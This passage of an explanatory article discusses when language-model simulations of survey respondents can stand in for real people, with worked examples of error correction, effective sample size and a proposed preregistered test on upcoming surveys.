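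A researcher can't verify this condition without human answers, so Hullman and colleagues conclude that agreement in earlier studies, however close, can't justify using simulated answers alone to confirm a hypothesis.

### Measuring and correcting the error

Researchers can instead question some real people, simulate the same people, and use the difference to correct a larger simulation, as Luo and colleagues did for simulated driving. Suppose 52% of 200 real people support a policy, but the model predicts 60%. The model has overstated support by 8 points. If it predicts 58% support among 10,000 other people from the same population, the corrected estimate is 58 − 8 = 50%. Prediction-powered inference, a version of this method for surveys, gives simulated answers less weight when they are less informative. If they are useless, the estimate stays close to the average of the real answers.

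Simulation has reduced the need for real data much less in studies of people than in studies of driving. One study combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones. The resulting estimate was at most as precise as one from 11,275 human decisions alone, a gain of about 13%. Gains were up to 14% in another study, which used 100 human responses to social surveys.

The gain from adding simulated people depends on the correlation r between simulated and real answers. With an unlimited number of simulated people, the effective human sample grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − r²). A correlation of 0.9, about the level in the driving tests, would make the effective sample about five times as large. A correlation of 0.35 would increase it by only 14%, and a correlation of 0.2, which Özkan cites as roughly the limit for individual predictions in a large study, would increase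 it by 4%.

Better models may raise these figures, but people's answers are partly unpredictable, and the same person may answer the same question differently on another day. Hullman and colleagues also ask whether a researcher who has collected enough human answers to measure the model's error still needs the simulation. A small survey often won't need it, but even a 13% gain could be worth having in an expensive health trial.

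### When nobody from the target has answered

As with simulated driving, a correction measured in one place may be wrong for another, unless the two differ only in ways that weighting can fix. Suppose a model overstates support for a policy by 8 points in a surveyed neighbouring country and understates it by 5 points in the target country. Subtracting 8 points from the target country's simulated figure would increase the error from 5 points to 13.

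Without human answers from the target population, a simulation can still help a researcher find confusing questions or think of possible explanations. Using it to screen ideas is riskier. In the comparison of 156 studies, language models produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant with people. Suppose 10 of 100 proposed messages really work, and a model predicts a significant effect for 81% of those and 83% of the others. The researcher would select about 83 messages, of which only about eight work. That is about 10%, the same share as if the researcher had chosen at random. Ranking the messages by predicted effect might do better, but the researcher would need a trial with people to find out.

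A researcher with no survey of a region may still have public totals, such as election results, sales figures or school enrolments, which offer a partial check on a simulation. If the simulation gets these badly wrong, it is unlikely to be right about attitudes. But it may match the totals only because the model recalled them, and it can match every total while being wrong about which people contributed to it.

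Measuring how much the error varies across other populations is more informative. If a simulation's errors in 20 varied countries average zero and have a standard deviation of 8 points, a reasonable margin for another similar country is about 16 points either way. As in the earlier example, surveying about 40 randomly chosen local people would be as informative. So even a very small survey could be better than the simulation, if the researcher can reach a fair sample.

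### A test on surveys not yet taken

Researchers could test whether simulation works for unsampled populations by predicting the results of several dozen surveys that are about to begin, including some in countries and communities with little online text. Before the interviews start, they would fix the model, prompts and profiles, and publish a predicted distribution of answers for every question. None of the real answers could then have been in the model's training data.

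The comparison should include cheap alternatives, such as the last survey of the same population, a weighted survey of a similar population, and random samples of 25, 50 and 100 local people. For each population, the researchers would report the averages, the total variation distance, the spread, and the differences between groups. They should separately score questions on which opinion has recently changed, because repeating the last survey's results will do well wherever opinion has stayed the same.

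If the simulations regularly do better than the old surveys and the samples of 50 people, including for populations with little documentation, they would be a reasonable substitute where interviews are impossible. If they do better only in rich countries with many published polls, they would mostly save money in places where researchers could have asked people anyway.
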